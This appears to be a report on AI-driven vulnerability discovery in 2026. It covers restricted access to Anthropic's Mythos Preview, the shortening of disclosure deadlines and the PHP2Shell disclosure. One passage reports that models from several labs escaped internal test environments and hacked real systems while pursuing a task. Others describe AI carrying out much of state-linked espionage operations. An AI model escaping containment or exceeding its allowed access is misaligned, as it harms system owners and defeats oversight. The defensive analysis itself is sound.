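By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical.

Mozilla made the most progress on repairs, though it had the advantage of fixing its own code. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

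The best test of the argument would be how many of the partners' ten thousand flaws no longer exist on users' machines, but Anthropic's May update does not give that number. It says the partners could not yet describe most of their findings without putting users at risk. For open-source software, the update lists 75 patches for 530 reported flaws, but Anthropic counted them when most of the 90-day periods still had weeks to run.

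Some benefits of early access do not depend on patches. At one partner bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Security companies can also use a model to write rules that block likely attacks while the software's maker is still working on a patch. Calculations of the head start leave out this kind of protection, which can begin the day a defender gets the model.

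### What attackers can do with ordinary models

Controlled access denies attackers only the capability that the restricted model has beyond the best model they can already use. For finding flaws, that difference is smaller than readers of the publicity around Mythos might expect. Anthropic said in May that many generally available models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which is generally available, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

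The difference was larger for exploits. Most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's comparison measure how well a model turns a known weakness into a working attack, and Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview a major advance in this ability. Holding the model back therefore probably denied attackers more help with exploiting flaws than with finding them.

Even this protection shrinks once a fix becomes public, because the fix shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment with GLM-5.3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The researchers gave it security fixes that Mozilla had published but had not yet sent to Firefox users. The model turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

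For flaws like these, the head start from controlled access protects users until the fix is published. After that, attackers no longer have to find the flaw themselves, so a model weaker than Mythos is enough, and users depend on how quickly the update reaches them. The date when attackers get a model as good as Mythos therefore hardly matters.

#### Misuse on record

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described operations that the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and spyware sellers, and they used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. It was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers without permission.

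This is what one would expect if controlled access worked, but it is weak evidence that it did, because Mythos had few users during those months and Anthropic could describe only the misuse it had noticed. The company also chose cases that were notable and new, so the report does not count every case. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines would not appear in any AI company's records.

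The cases also show how much attackers can do with less capable models. The Pioneer's *Anthropic foils AI misuse for cyber, bio threats* (2026) summarises one in which an espionage group with links to the Russian state used AI to automate much of its work, from sending deceptive emails to stealing data. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations among the group's targets. In several other cases, AI systems carried out large parts of an attack while people mostly chose the targets and looked through the stolen data.

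Anthropic argued that this speeding-up of whole operations is a greater risk than AI developing exploits on a large scale. If so, restricting the models best at finding and exploiting flaws addresses the smaller part of the problem. Attackers can get much of the other help they want, such as writing emails or sorting files, from a model with no special cyber skills.

### Who was left out

For the first two months, almost no one who looks after software had access to Mythos Preview. This was not entirely Anthropic's choice. According to Axios, the Wall Street Journal reported in late April that the White House had urged the company not to broaden access, for national security reasons.

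Some of those left out gained indirectly. A small clinic that runs Windows benefits when Microsoft, a Glasswing partner, finds and fixes a flaw, provided the clinic installs the update. The clinic gets no such help with a booking system that a local contractor wrote for it. The contractor has to use a general model, which may refuse to test the system properly.

Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, so many maintainers received the model's findings without having the model to help them respond. OpenAI offered selected maintainers of critical projects conditional access to its security tool, along with credits to pay for it. Any maintainer has been able to apply for Anthropic's Defense Access since October, but by then Kimi K3.1 Pro was about to come out.

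Access has also been uneven among governments. In May, OpenAI was helping American federal, state and local agencies and international allies to join its programme. Anthropic planned to work with the US and allied governments to expand Glasswing. A hospital or power company outside these countries could benefit from fixes to widely used products, but it had little chance of using the model on its own systems.

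Security companies pass some of the advantage on to their customers. OpenAI gave models with fewer restrictions to vendors including Cisco, SentinelOne and Snyk because their products already protect many customers. These customers may get better alerts, or a warning about a dangerous component, without applying to OpenAI. But they have to pay for the product, and the vendor decides which problems to work on.

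Refusals make work harder for honest users who have not been vetted. A defender whose request a leading model refuses can now do some of the same work with an open-weight model, which may also be much cheaper. AISI put the cost of a long simulated attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers can also switch to open-weight models, so refusals by ordinary models do less to stop them but still hinder defenders who want the best model.

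### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos without permission. They had gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report that a group of unauthorised users had accessed its Mythos model through an outside vendor's systems, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). It had not confirmed the report at that point. The group had reportedly used the model regularly for two weeks, though not for cybersecurity.

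If Bloomberg's account is right, the restriction failed on the first day, when a small group gained access but apparently did no harm. Defenders would have had no head start over a criminal or spy with the same access. Every partner and vendor with access to a restricted model has to be secure, so admitting more defenders also creates more ways for access to leak. This is an argument for the strict account rules that both companies now apply, and against judging a programme only by how many defenders it admits.

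### Who should choose

When an AI company chooses who may use its best model, it partly determines whose software gets repaired first. JPMorganChase was one of Anthropic's launch partners, but most other banks were not. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which also got early access, compete with security firms that had to wait. The AI company may want to do business with the organisations it selects, and the people whose safety depends on the choice have no say in it.

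OpenAI answers by pointing to its policy of clear criteria and wide admission. Anthropic argues that safeguards were still too weak for a general release. On that view, such a release would have been fairer among defenders but would also have armed attackers.

Anthropic also wants governments to take over some of these decisions. In June, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing of AI models for cyber and other serious risks. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists five principles for legislation, including risk assessments, testing and audits, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies.

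In its reply, Anthropic gives a good reason not to release such a model to everyone, but it does not explain why it should be the one to choose who gets access. Amodei's five principles cover how companies build and test their models, not which defenders get early access, so a maintainer whom Anthropic turned down would still have to appeal to Anthropic.

### The pause on general releases

In the same essay, published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that "we recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until Anthropic could improve the automated screens it calls misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei says the classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. The pause, which Eadicicco (2026) also reported in *Anthropic is pausing the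 release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, delayed some launches.

Anthropic can offer the tiers, selling a strong model to the public and relaxing the limits for vetted users, only if these classifiers reliably block attacks by everyone else. When the classifiers are too weak for a new model, the company has to withhold that model from the public, including the many honest users who would never have triggered a block.

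Vetting users also does not stop a model from acting on its own. CyberScoop reports that over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal test environments, and that some hacked into real systems while pursuing a task. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed full use of one frontier model, even by its own staff, while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

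Amodei hopes that other companies will follow Anthropic's example, but the pause applies only to Anthropic. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in the same month.

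## Coordinated disclosure: deadlines, secrecy and whether secrecy still protects

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes it later, at an agreed or announced time. For years, the usual limit on secrecy was 90 days. On 13 November 2026 Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, announced that it would cut its limit to 30 days by January 2028. Three days later Anthropic announced a 30-day limit for serious flaws, starting in January 2027. Both argued that a flaw is now less likely to stay secret for three months, because so many people can search the same code with AI.

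### From full disclosure to a deadline

In the 1990s, researchers who believed in *full disclosure* published the flaws they found without waiting for a patch. Users could then switch off or shield the affected program, and the embarrassment pushed software companies to repair flaws they might have ignored. The companies wanted researchers to tell only them, because a published flaw endangers every user until a patch exists. But when only the company knew of a flaw, it had little reason to hurry, and its customers could not protect themselves because they did not know the flaw existed.

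Some companies tried to silence researchers who found vulnerabilities. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, recalls that well-meaning researchers frequently faced legal threats or prosecution, and credits the full disclosure movement with showing the industry that this was counterproductive. In Valsorda's account, coordinated disclosure was partly a trade in which researchers kept quiet for a while and companies stopped using the law against them.

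A deadline prevents a vendor from using secrecy about a flaw to delay the repair indefinitely. CERT/CC adopted one in 2000 and normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists.

Arora, Telang and Xu modelled the effect of a time limit on secrecy in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In their model, a software company patches later than is best for society because its customers bear much of the damage from attacks. A shorter period of secrecy pushes the company to patch sooner.

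### Google's limit: 90 days, then 60, then 30

Project Zero started in 2014 with a limit of 90 days and has adjusted the rule several times. In 2015 it added up to 14 days of grace for a maker whose patch was nearly ready. In 2020 it began publishing on day 90 even if the patch had come out much earlier. From 2021, under a rule called "90 + 30", it gave the maker 90 days to produce a patch and, if the maker did so, waited another 30 days before publishing so that users could install it.

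The newest rule, which *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) calls "Full X", drops the extra wait. Project Zero publishes the details X days after reporting a vulnerability, regardless of when the patch comes out. X is currently 90 and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The table shows when Project Zero publishes under each version of the rule.

| Maker releases the patch | 90 + 30 | Full 90 | Full 60 | Full 30 |
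| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30, before the patch |
| Day 90 | Day 120 | Day 90 | Day 60, before the patch | Day 30, before the patch |

For now, the new rule gives users more time than the old one if their software's maker patches quickly. If the patch comes out on day 47, they have 43 days to install it before the details appear, compared with 30 under the old rule, but from February they will have 13.

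Project Zero stopped holding back its write-ups for an extra 30 days because it no longer believes the delay protects anyone. Attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that Silvanovich treats the delay between patch and exploit as roughly zero. Holding back the write-up may then do harm by leading users to believe, wrongly, that the flaw is still secret.

Project Zero also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Under the old rule, it often exchanged several messages with a maker about a single flaw to agree whether the patch had fixed it and whether a grace period applied. A disclosure date that depends only on the day of the report needs no negotiation, and both sides can automate it. The team will still check the patches, but the result will not change the date.

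Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* shortens the deadline to seven days for a flaw that attackers are already using. The team publishes at once if someone else has made the details public, and early if the maker asks. It can also wait longer if publication would probably cause harm on a huge scale that a delay would help prevent. It has delayed publication for this reason five times in 12 years, including for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

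### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed date for publication. A security engineer reviews each finding, the company reports it privately, and publication usually waits for the maker's explicit consent. OpenAI may publish without consent if it has credible evidence of attacks, if it can't reach the maker, if the maker has not acted with appropriate diligence, if the law requires it, or if publication is essential to protect OpenAI, its users or the public. Instead of publishing, it can alert a national response team or an agency such as CISA.

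This arrangement suits a maker that is slow but working in good faith. It puts much less pressure on makers than the model by Arora and colleagues does, because a maker can't tell how long OpenAI will wait. OpenAI also checks whether it uses the affected software itself, which lets it protect its own systems while most other users don't know about the vulnerability. Every finder has this advantage, but a company that searches code on a large scale has it more often.

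Anthropic sets fixed disclosure deadlines and is shortening them. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) confirms the move to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws. The new deadlines apply to reports that Anthropic sends on or after 1 January 2027, and earlier reports keep their original deadlines.

| | Reports before 2027 | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
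| --- | --- | --- |
| High or critical flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Flaw that attackers already use | 7 days | 7 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Maker does not reply: Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator | After 30 days | After 15 days |

Anthropic says the old norms rested on the assumptions that people would write fixes at human speed and that a second finder was unlikely to come across the same flaw. It considers both out of date. Models can now help write fixes, and Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, though it gives no figure.

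Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows some flexibility in these deadlines. A maintainer who is making progress as the deadline approaches may get 14 more days on request, which moves the deadline for a serious flaw to day 44. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view of how severe a flaw is, so a maintainer who rates it medium instead of high gets 45 days, or 59 with the extension. Anthropic will agree on a separate schedule for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure, and for flaws that can't be fixed without changing a shared technical standard.

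The new limits also don't cover findings that no person has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic did not say what deadline those findings follow.

Part of Anthropic's disclosure policy has confused readers. VulnCheck noted that the old version contained two timelines: Anthropic aimed to share details with defenders after 90 days or once a patch was out, whichever came first, and it generally waited 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. These are compatible if Anthropic first publishes enough for users to recognise and patch the flaw, and publishes the full account later. But Anthropic does not define how "details" differ from "full technical details", and the 2027 version keeps both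 timelines, with shorter periods.

Anthropic has also been slow to enforce its own 90-day limit. In November it was still withholding some high- and critical-severity reports that had passed the limit, and it gave those maintainers 30 more days before it would publish. Such leniency protects users of unpatched programs, but maintainers who see deadlines pass without consequence have less reason to believe the next deadline.

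### The chance that a flaw stays secret

The case for shorter limits depends heavily on how fast others rediscover a flaw. Suppose they do so at a constant rate *r* per year. In any short interval d*t*, the chance of rediscovery is *r* × d*t*, so the probability *P* that the flaw is still secret shrinks according to d*P*/d*t* = −*rP*. Since *P* is 1 on the day of discovery, the probability after *t* years is

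*P*(*t*) = exp(−*rt*)

where exp stands for the exponential function.

Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (RAND, 2017) provides a well-known estimate of *r*. They studied about 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had kept to itself, and estimated that outsiders would discover and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. That means exp(−*r*) = 0.943, so *r* is about 0.059.

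The table gives the chance that a flaw is still secret after 30 and 90 days at this rate and at two higher ones. The higher rates are illustrative, not measured. At the last rate, half of all flaws lose their secrecy within 90 days.

| Rediscovery rate per year | Still secret after 30 days | Still secret after 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.059 (RAND) | 99.5% | 98.6% |
| 0.59 (ten times RAND) | 95.3% | 86.5% |
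| 2.8 (half rediscovered in 90 days) | 79% | 50% |

At RAND's rediscovery rate, a finder who keeps 1,000 flaws secret for 90 days can expect outsiders to rediscover about 14 of them, compared with 5 in 30 days. A 90-day limit added little risk under those conditions. At ten times the rate, outsiders would rediscover 135 flaws in 90 days and 47 in 30, so the extra 60 days would expose 88 more flaws.

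#### Why similar models raise the rate

If *n* people search independently and each would find the flaw at a rate λ, then *r* = *n*λ. With λ = 0.003 a year, 20 people give *r* = 0.06, close to RAND's figure, and 200 people give *r* = 0.6. AI raises *n* because people without years of training can now search code, and it raises λ because a model reads code faster than an expert.

The use of similar models also makes it more likely that two people will find the same flaw. Two people who give the same model similar instructions are likely to find more of the same flaws than two human experts, who may follow different hunches. Ablon and Bogart studied flaws that skilled people found before such models existed, so their rediscovery rate is probably too low for flaws that AI finds today.

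Some maintainers reached this conclusion in April. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Tarreau, 2026) quotes a message in which Jeremy Stanley said he was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could trivially discover any flaw found with a language model, and to stop working on such flaws under embargo. If that assumption were right, *r* would be very large. But *r* may differ between an easy flaw in a popular program and a subtle one that took an unreleased model days to find.

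#### What a constant rate leaves out

The formula uses the same rediscovery rate for every flaw on every day, but in practice the rate jumps when a better model comes out. Suppose a flaw spends 60 days at RAND's rate and then 30 days at ten times that rate because someone released a strong open-weight model. The chance of rediscovery over the 90 days is about 5.6%, four times as high as without the release, and most of that risk falls in the last 30 days. A finder who knows such a model is coming has good reason to press for a patch before the release.

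RAND's own results also show that the constant rate is a rough approximation. A rate of 0.059 implies that a flaw stays secret for 17 years on average, but Ablon and Bogart estimated an average life of 6.9 years. Setting the rate from that average gives 0.145, and a 96.5% chance that a flaw is still secret after 90 days.

The model also does not distinguish between the kinds of people who might rediscover a flaw. Another defender will probably report it again, which takes some of the maintainer's time but harms nobody, whereas a criminal will keep quiet and use it. Estimates that rely on public disclosures, as RAND's did, miss criminals and spies who never reveal what they found.

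### When the fix gives the flaw away

Open-source projects face a further difficulty because their maintainers usually write and discuss changes in public. In spring 2026, security researcher Hyunwoo Kim saw that the fix for a Linux flaw called Copy Fail was incomplete. Following common practice among Linux developers, Kim posted a further fix in public but explained its importance only to a closed list of security engineers. Someone else noticed the fix, understood its importance and said so. According to Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, this forced Kim to disclose the flaw, now called Dirty Frag, before patches were ready.

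In that case a person had to notice the change. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, believes that machines now watch for such changes. His example is a flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web traffic. OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, records that the OCaml security team received a private report on 11 August and that a proposed fix appeared in public on 14 August.

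Maintainers would normally discuss a security fix for a few days and release a new version within a week or two. The programmer Willison (2026) reports that about ten minutes after one such fix became public, Madhavapeddy's website was receiving requests that tested for the flaw. Madhavapeddy took this as a sign that automated programs monitor public code repositories.

Madhavapeddy then searched for the flaw as an attacker would, giving AI agents only a rough idea of what it was about. Claude Fable refused the task, so Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. The agents found the flaw, which means a rumour would have been enough to attack sites before the patch came out. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes the conclusion that open-source projects will have to change how they respond to security flaws.

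The ten-minute figure comes from one website and refers to attempted break-ins, not successful ones. Automated scanners also constantly try common attacks on websites, so some of the requests might have arrived anyway. Madhavapeddy's test with the agents is better evidence because it directly shows how little an attacker needs to know.

Neither result shows that secrecy failed before the fix appeared, and Madhavapeddy describes no probes during the three days between the private report and the public fix. The case does suggest that users are exposed after the fix becomes public and before they have a new version to install. Maintainers could shorten that period by preparing the fix in private and publishing it in the same hour as the new version. This would require more secrecy before the release, and maintainers would have to stop relying on secrecy once the fix was out.

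Finders themselves give away smaller hints. Project Zero names the company, the product and the date soon after each report. Anthropic lists its findings as hashes, short fingerprints computed from a text. An outsider can later check a hash against the published details but can't work back from it to the flaw. Anthropic names the project only when the disclosure period ends. A product's name alone gives an attacker much less information than Madhavapeddy gave the agents, especially if many people already search that product for flaws. The name could matter more for a small library that nobody was looking at.

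### Valsorda and Red Hat on reports and embargoes

Valsorda, who once led the security team for the programming language Go, used to teach its new members that vulnerability reports deserved special treatment. Maintainers could ignore an ordinary request, but they owed the finder of a flaw a quick answer and public credit. In return, the finder gave the project two scarce things, knowledge of the flaw and silence until the fix was ready.

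By June 2026 Valsorda no longer thought that either was scarce. Maintainers can run a model and get much the same list of suspected flaws as an outside researcher. Attackers can run one too, so they don't need to wait for an announcement. The hard part is deciding which suspected flaws are real, and maintainers can't leave that to a stranger whose judgement they have no reason to trust. On this view, maintainers protect users better by triaging and fixing flaws quickly, and by preventing new ones, than by answering every report.

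The argument depends on maintainers and attackers both having strong models. Valsorda conceded in June that not everyone could run them yet, and expected open-weight models to catch up in one to three months. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not become free to download until November, and many maintainers could not get access to the strongest restricted models before October.

The argument also has an internal difficulty, because Valsorda thinks attackers probably face the same triage problem as defenders. If so, a confirmed report is still valuable to them, since it identifies one real flaw in a long list of doubtful ones. Publishing it before the patch would spare them the work of checking, so secrecy still gives some protection even if attackers can find the same suspected flaw themselves.

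Some projects are giving up secrecy only for less severe flaws. In October curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in its public issue tracker. *Dear Open Source Developers* (Bressers, 2026) recommends that other projects do something similar, because they are overwhelmed by reports and could treat the less severe ones as ordinary bugs. Project Zero, by contrast, ignores severity when it sets a disclosure date. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. If so, minor flaws may not stay hidden, but curl can accept their discovery because they would do less harm.

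#### The case for human trust

Red Hat's *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026), named after a nickname for the flood of newly found flaws, argues that the speed of AI does not remove the need for a process run by people and based on trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) makes the same case in Spanish, arguing that specialists still have to confirm a finding, judge its real effect, write a reliable fix and tell the operators of affected systems how to protect themselves. This takes cooperation among researchers, volunteer projects, engineers and users who trust one another.

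The company complained about Copy Fail because the finders told the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the system, but not the companies that build complete systems from it. As with a shared library, most users get the fix only through those companies. Valsorda's advice works best for a project that can find a flaw, fix it and ship the new version by itself. It helps less when the fix has to go through many suppliers, who all need to be ready on the same day.

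Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, expects many more disclosures that involve several parties, as people use AI tools to examine the same basic code. Such disclosures are hard to keep secret, as the broken embargo on the PHP flaws of October showed. If each organisation in an embargo has a 1% chance of leaking, the probability that none of five leaks is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. With 30 organisations, it falls to 74%. These numbers are again only illustrative, but they show the drawback of Red Hat's approach. Every supplier that gets a warning can prepare a patch, but is also another possible source of a leak.

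An embargo can be useful even if it is short. *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit* (Space Rogue, 2026) describes one in November that gave the security company Semgrep less than a day's notice of a serious flaw. Semgrep's staff used the time to add protections to their product and write warnings to customers. Then other companies published about six hours early, before the flawed software's maker had released its patch. Space Rogue, who works for Semgrep, regards an embargo as an agreement among people trying to fix a problem before criminals can exploit it. He thinks companies that break one for publicity lose the trust that gets them early warnings.

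Red Hat's rules limit an embargo to the people essential to the repair and favour a period typically shorter than 30 days, at the end of which the flaw and the fix are published together. The plans of Anthropic and Project Zero are therefore close to what Red Hat already prefers. Red Hat and Valsorda disagree about whether a few weeks of secrecy are still worth organising. That depends on *r*, on the risk of leaks, and on how many suppliers need the time.

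### What a shorter limit costs a slow maintainer

If a volunteer needs 60 days to write and release a patch, and the finder keeps the flaw secret until then, users are exposed only if an outsider rediscovers it first, and only from that day on. For a patch released on day *T*, the average exposure is *T* − (1 − exp(−*rT*))/*r* days, with *r* now measured per day. If the finder instead publishes on day 30, the flaw is public for 30 days before users can get a patch.

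The next table uses the same three rates and gives the average number of days on which an outsider knows of the flaw and no patch exists. The last column shows the share of such volunteers who would have to speed up and patch by day 30 for the shorter limit to reduce the total.

| Rediscovery rate per year | Secret until a patch on day 60 | Patch on day 30 | Published on day 30, patch on day 60 | Share that must speed up |
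| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.059 (RAND) | 0.3 days | 0.1 days | 30.1 days | 99% |
| 0.59 | 2.8 days | 0.7 days | 30.7 days | 93% |
| 2.8 | 11.9 days | 3.2 days | 33.2 days | 71% |

Even at ten times RAND's rediscovery rate, a volunteer who meets the shorter limit saves users only about two days of exposure on average, while one who misses it adds 28. A higher rediscovery rate therefore doesn't justify a 30-day limit unless the limit also makes most slow makers faster. If Stanley's assumption is right and others can find almost any AI-found flaw at once, the calculation changes, because users are exposed for nearly the whole 60 days whatever the finder does.

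The calculation treats a day on which one outsider knows of the flaw as equal to a day on which everyone does. This exaggerates the danger of secrecy and so favours the short limit. Two omissions favour a longer one. The calculation ignores what users can do after publication, such as switching off the affected feature. It also counts only one flaw, although a company that reorganises its work to meet a 30-day limit will repair later flaws faster too.

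Makers raised similar worries when Project Zero consulted them. They feared that a sudden change would expose unpatched flaws to attackers while they were still improving their processes. Some thought it would make them fix Project Zero's findings before worse flaws that had no deadline. Others might decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. Project Zero therefore chose to shorten the deadline in two steps.

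Anthropic's change for serious flaws comes in a single step, and many of its reports go to volunteers. Anthropic includes guidance with each report and, where it can, a suggested patch. But the maintainer still has to check and publish the patch, and other people cause some of the delay. According to Willison, Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, said in August that the code-hosting site GitHub was taking three to four weeks to assign a CVE number instead of two or three days. That is most of a 30-day period, so Craig-Wood releases new versions before the number is assigned.

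Many flaws may reach their deadlines unpatched. By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source projects and knew of patches for 629. Some of the reports were recent, some may be mistaken, and maintainers may have patched other flaws without telling anyone. Even so, with a deadline a third as long, more maintainers will still be working on a patch when it arrives, unless they get faster.

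Anthropic also agrees on a manageable pace with a project's maintainer before sending many findings. This limits the maintainer's workload, but the disclosure period starts only when Anthropic sends the report, while others can rediscover the flaw at any time. In May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed high- or critical-severity flaws that it had not yet reported. If a flaw waits 60 days to be reported and then gets a 30-day deadline, it goes 90 days without a public warning, and the maintainer cannot begin the repair for the first 60.

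## The PHP flaws of October 2026: a coordinated disclosure from start to finish

On 21 October 2026 the PHP project released patches for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell. Its developers had worked on the flaws in secret for ten weeks, and by the end close to 100 companies knew about them. The secret got out a day before the release. The case is the fullest public test so far of coordinated disclosure for flaws found with AI.

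When a visitor opens a page on a site that uses the programming language PHP, the web server runs a PHP program to build the page. By some estimates, more than 70% of all websites use PHP, including those that run on WordPress, the most popular software for publishing websites. The two flaws were in parts of PHP itself that nearly every request uses, so a site could be vulnerable even if its own code was carefully written. Under the right conditions, an attacker could run programs on the server without logging in. PHP's developers rated both flaws 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

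### A warning in 2024

In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab spent almost two months examining PHP's code, in the first outside audit for years. It found 27 vulnerabilities but judged the code favourably overall, according to heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*. While fixing a flaw Quarkslab had found, a PHP developer noticed signs of another problem, which two years later turned out to be one of the October flaws.

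In *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of PHP's core developers, explains why no repair followed. The security team drew up several fixes, but each had a serious drawback. Some would have broken existing PHP programs, some could have given attackers a new way to knock sites offline, and others required changes to so many third-party extensions that coordinating them seemed impossible.

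Somebody had suggested a theoretical attack, but nobody had found a real one. The team therefore had to weigh the definite drawbacks of a fix against a danger it could not demonstrate, while other findings from the audit had a clear impact. The team also decided by consensus, so one firm objection could delay any fix. Only a few people knew that part of PHP well enough to do the work, and they had other duties. The repair stalled and restarted for months.

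The foundation called the delay a "structural failure" and blamed it on how the team made decisions and on its lack of resources. The team has since begun to allow majority decisions. Putting proven dangers first was reasonable in 2024, but the team never decided whether to leave the problem alone or accept the drawbacks of a fix, so PHP still had no patch when AI models made it much easier to look for an attack.

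### Several finds in ten weeks

PHP's developers had access to restricted AI models. Earlier in 2026 they scanned PHP with Claude Mythos, with help from the open-source security project Alpha-Omega, and they later used OpenAI's Daybreak Red to check reports. But the foundation credits outside researchers with showing how dangerous the problem from 2024 was. The security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for open-source security. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a working attack with the same cause as the 2024 problem.

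OpenAI independently reported that cause on the same day. The cloud security company Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August, and OpenAI added more on 18 September. On the night of 16 October, Chainguard, which supplies ready-to-run packages of open-source software, also found the problem. It used its own tools and a leading AI model, with a basic request to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP.

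Wiz reported this flaw 13 days after Calif did. At the rediscovery rate that RAND estimated in 2017, the chance of someone else finding a given flaw that soon is about 0.2%. A single famous case can't establish a new rate, and not all of these discoveries were fully independent. Calif and OpenAI were working in the same programme, and one of the original researchers had told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. But OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes Wiz's discovery of both flaws as independent, so it is the best evidence of rediscovery in the group. The timing also fits a rediscovery rate that jumps when models improve, since about two years passed without a known attack and then several teams found one within weeks.

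Calif found the flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model on general sale rather than restricted to vetted defenders. PHP's developers therefore had reason to doubt that the flaw would stay secret for long.

### Who had to know before the release

The repair took ten weeks partly because the same mistake could appear in many places in PHP's code. Volker Dusch, the PHP Foundation's AI security engineer in residence, said the developers had to fix every instance, since missing one would have meant another release. Full-time developers at the foundation dropped their other work and eventually worked through weekends.

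PHP reaches most of its users through other suppliers, which added to the work. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Dusch explains that the project publishes source code, but most people get PHP from a version of Linux such as Debian, Ubuntu or Red Hat, or as an *image*, a package that contains a program and everything it needs to run. Other people then build their own images on top of those. If PHP had published the patch without warning, attackers could have studied it while most users waited for their supplier to package it.

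PHP's team therefore gave the patch to distributors early. It also helped coordinate fixes for some versions that PHP no longer supports. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts that the team did not know. Companies that run web application firewalls, which filter harmful traffic before it reaches a site, got time to prepare protection for customers who would not patch immediately. OpenAI and its partners also informed the White House, CISA and governments abroad.

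Telling so many organisations was risky. If each has an illustrative 1% chance of leaking, the probability that none of 100 will leak is only 37%. By that measure, PHP did well to keep the flaws secret for about 70 days. A 30-day deadline would have passed on 10 September, almost six weeks before the patches were ready.

### The last 23 hours

The team had planned to release the patches on 22 October. On the afternoon of 20 October, the CVE numbers of the two flaws began to circulate online, with a wrong release time and a severity score of 10. One of the people who leaked them was a Hacker News user who wanted to warn others to patch quickly. According to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, the user had not known of any embargo and later apologised.

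The numbers included no technical details, but they made it public that PHP had two serious flaws to look for. PHP's team announced the release publicly and moved it a day earlier. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the team waited to publish the patches because distributors were still packaging them, so many users would have had no easy way to update. The team reserved the right to release even earlier if details came out or attackers began using the flaws, according to the public notice quoted in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026).

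| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE numbers begin to circulate |
| About 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake |
| 21 October, 03:02 | Cloudflare switches on protection for its customers |
| 07:41 | Chainguard publishes images that contain the fix |
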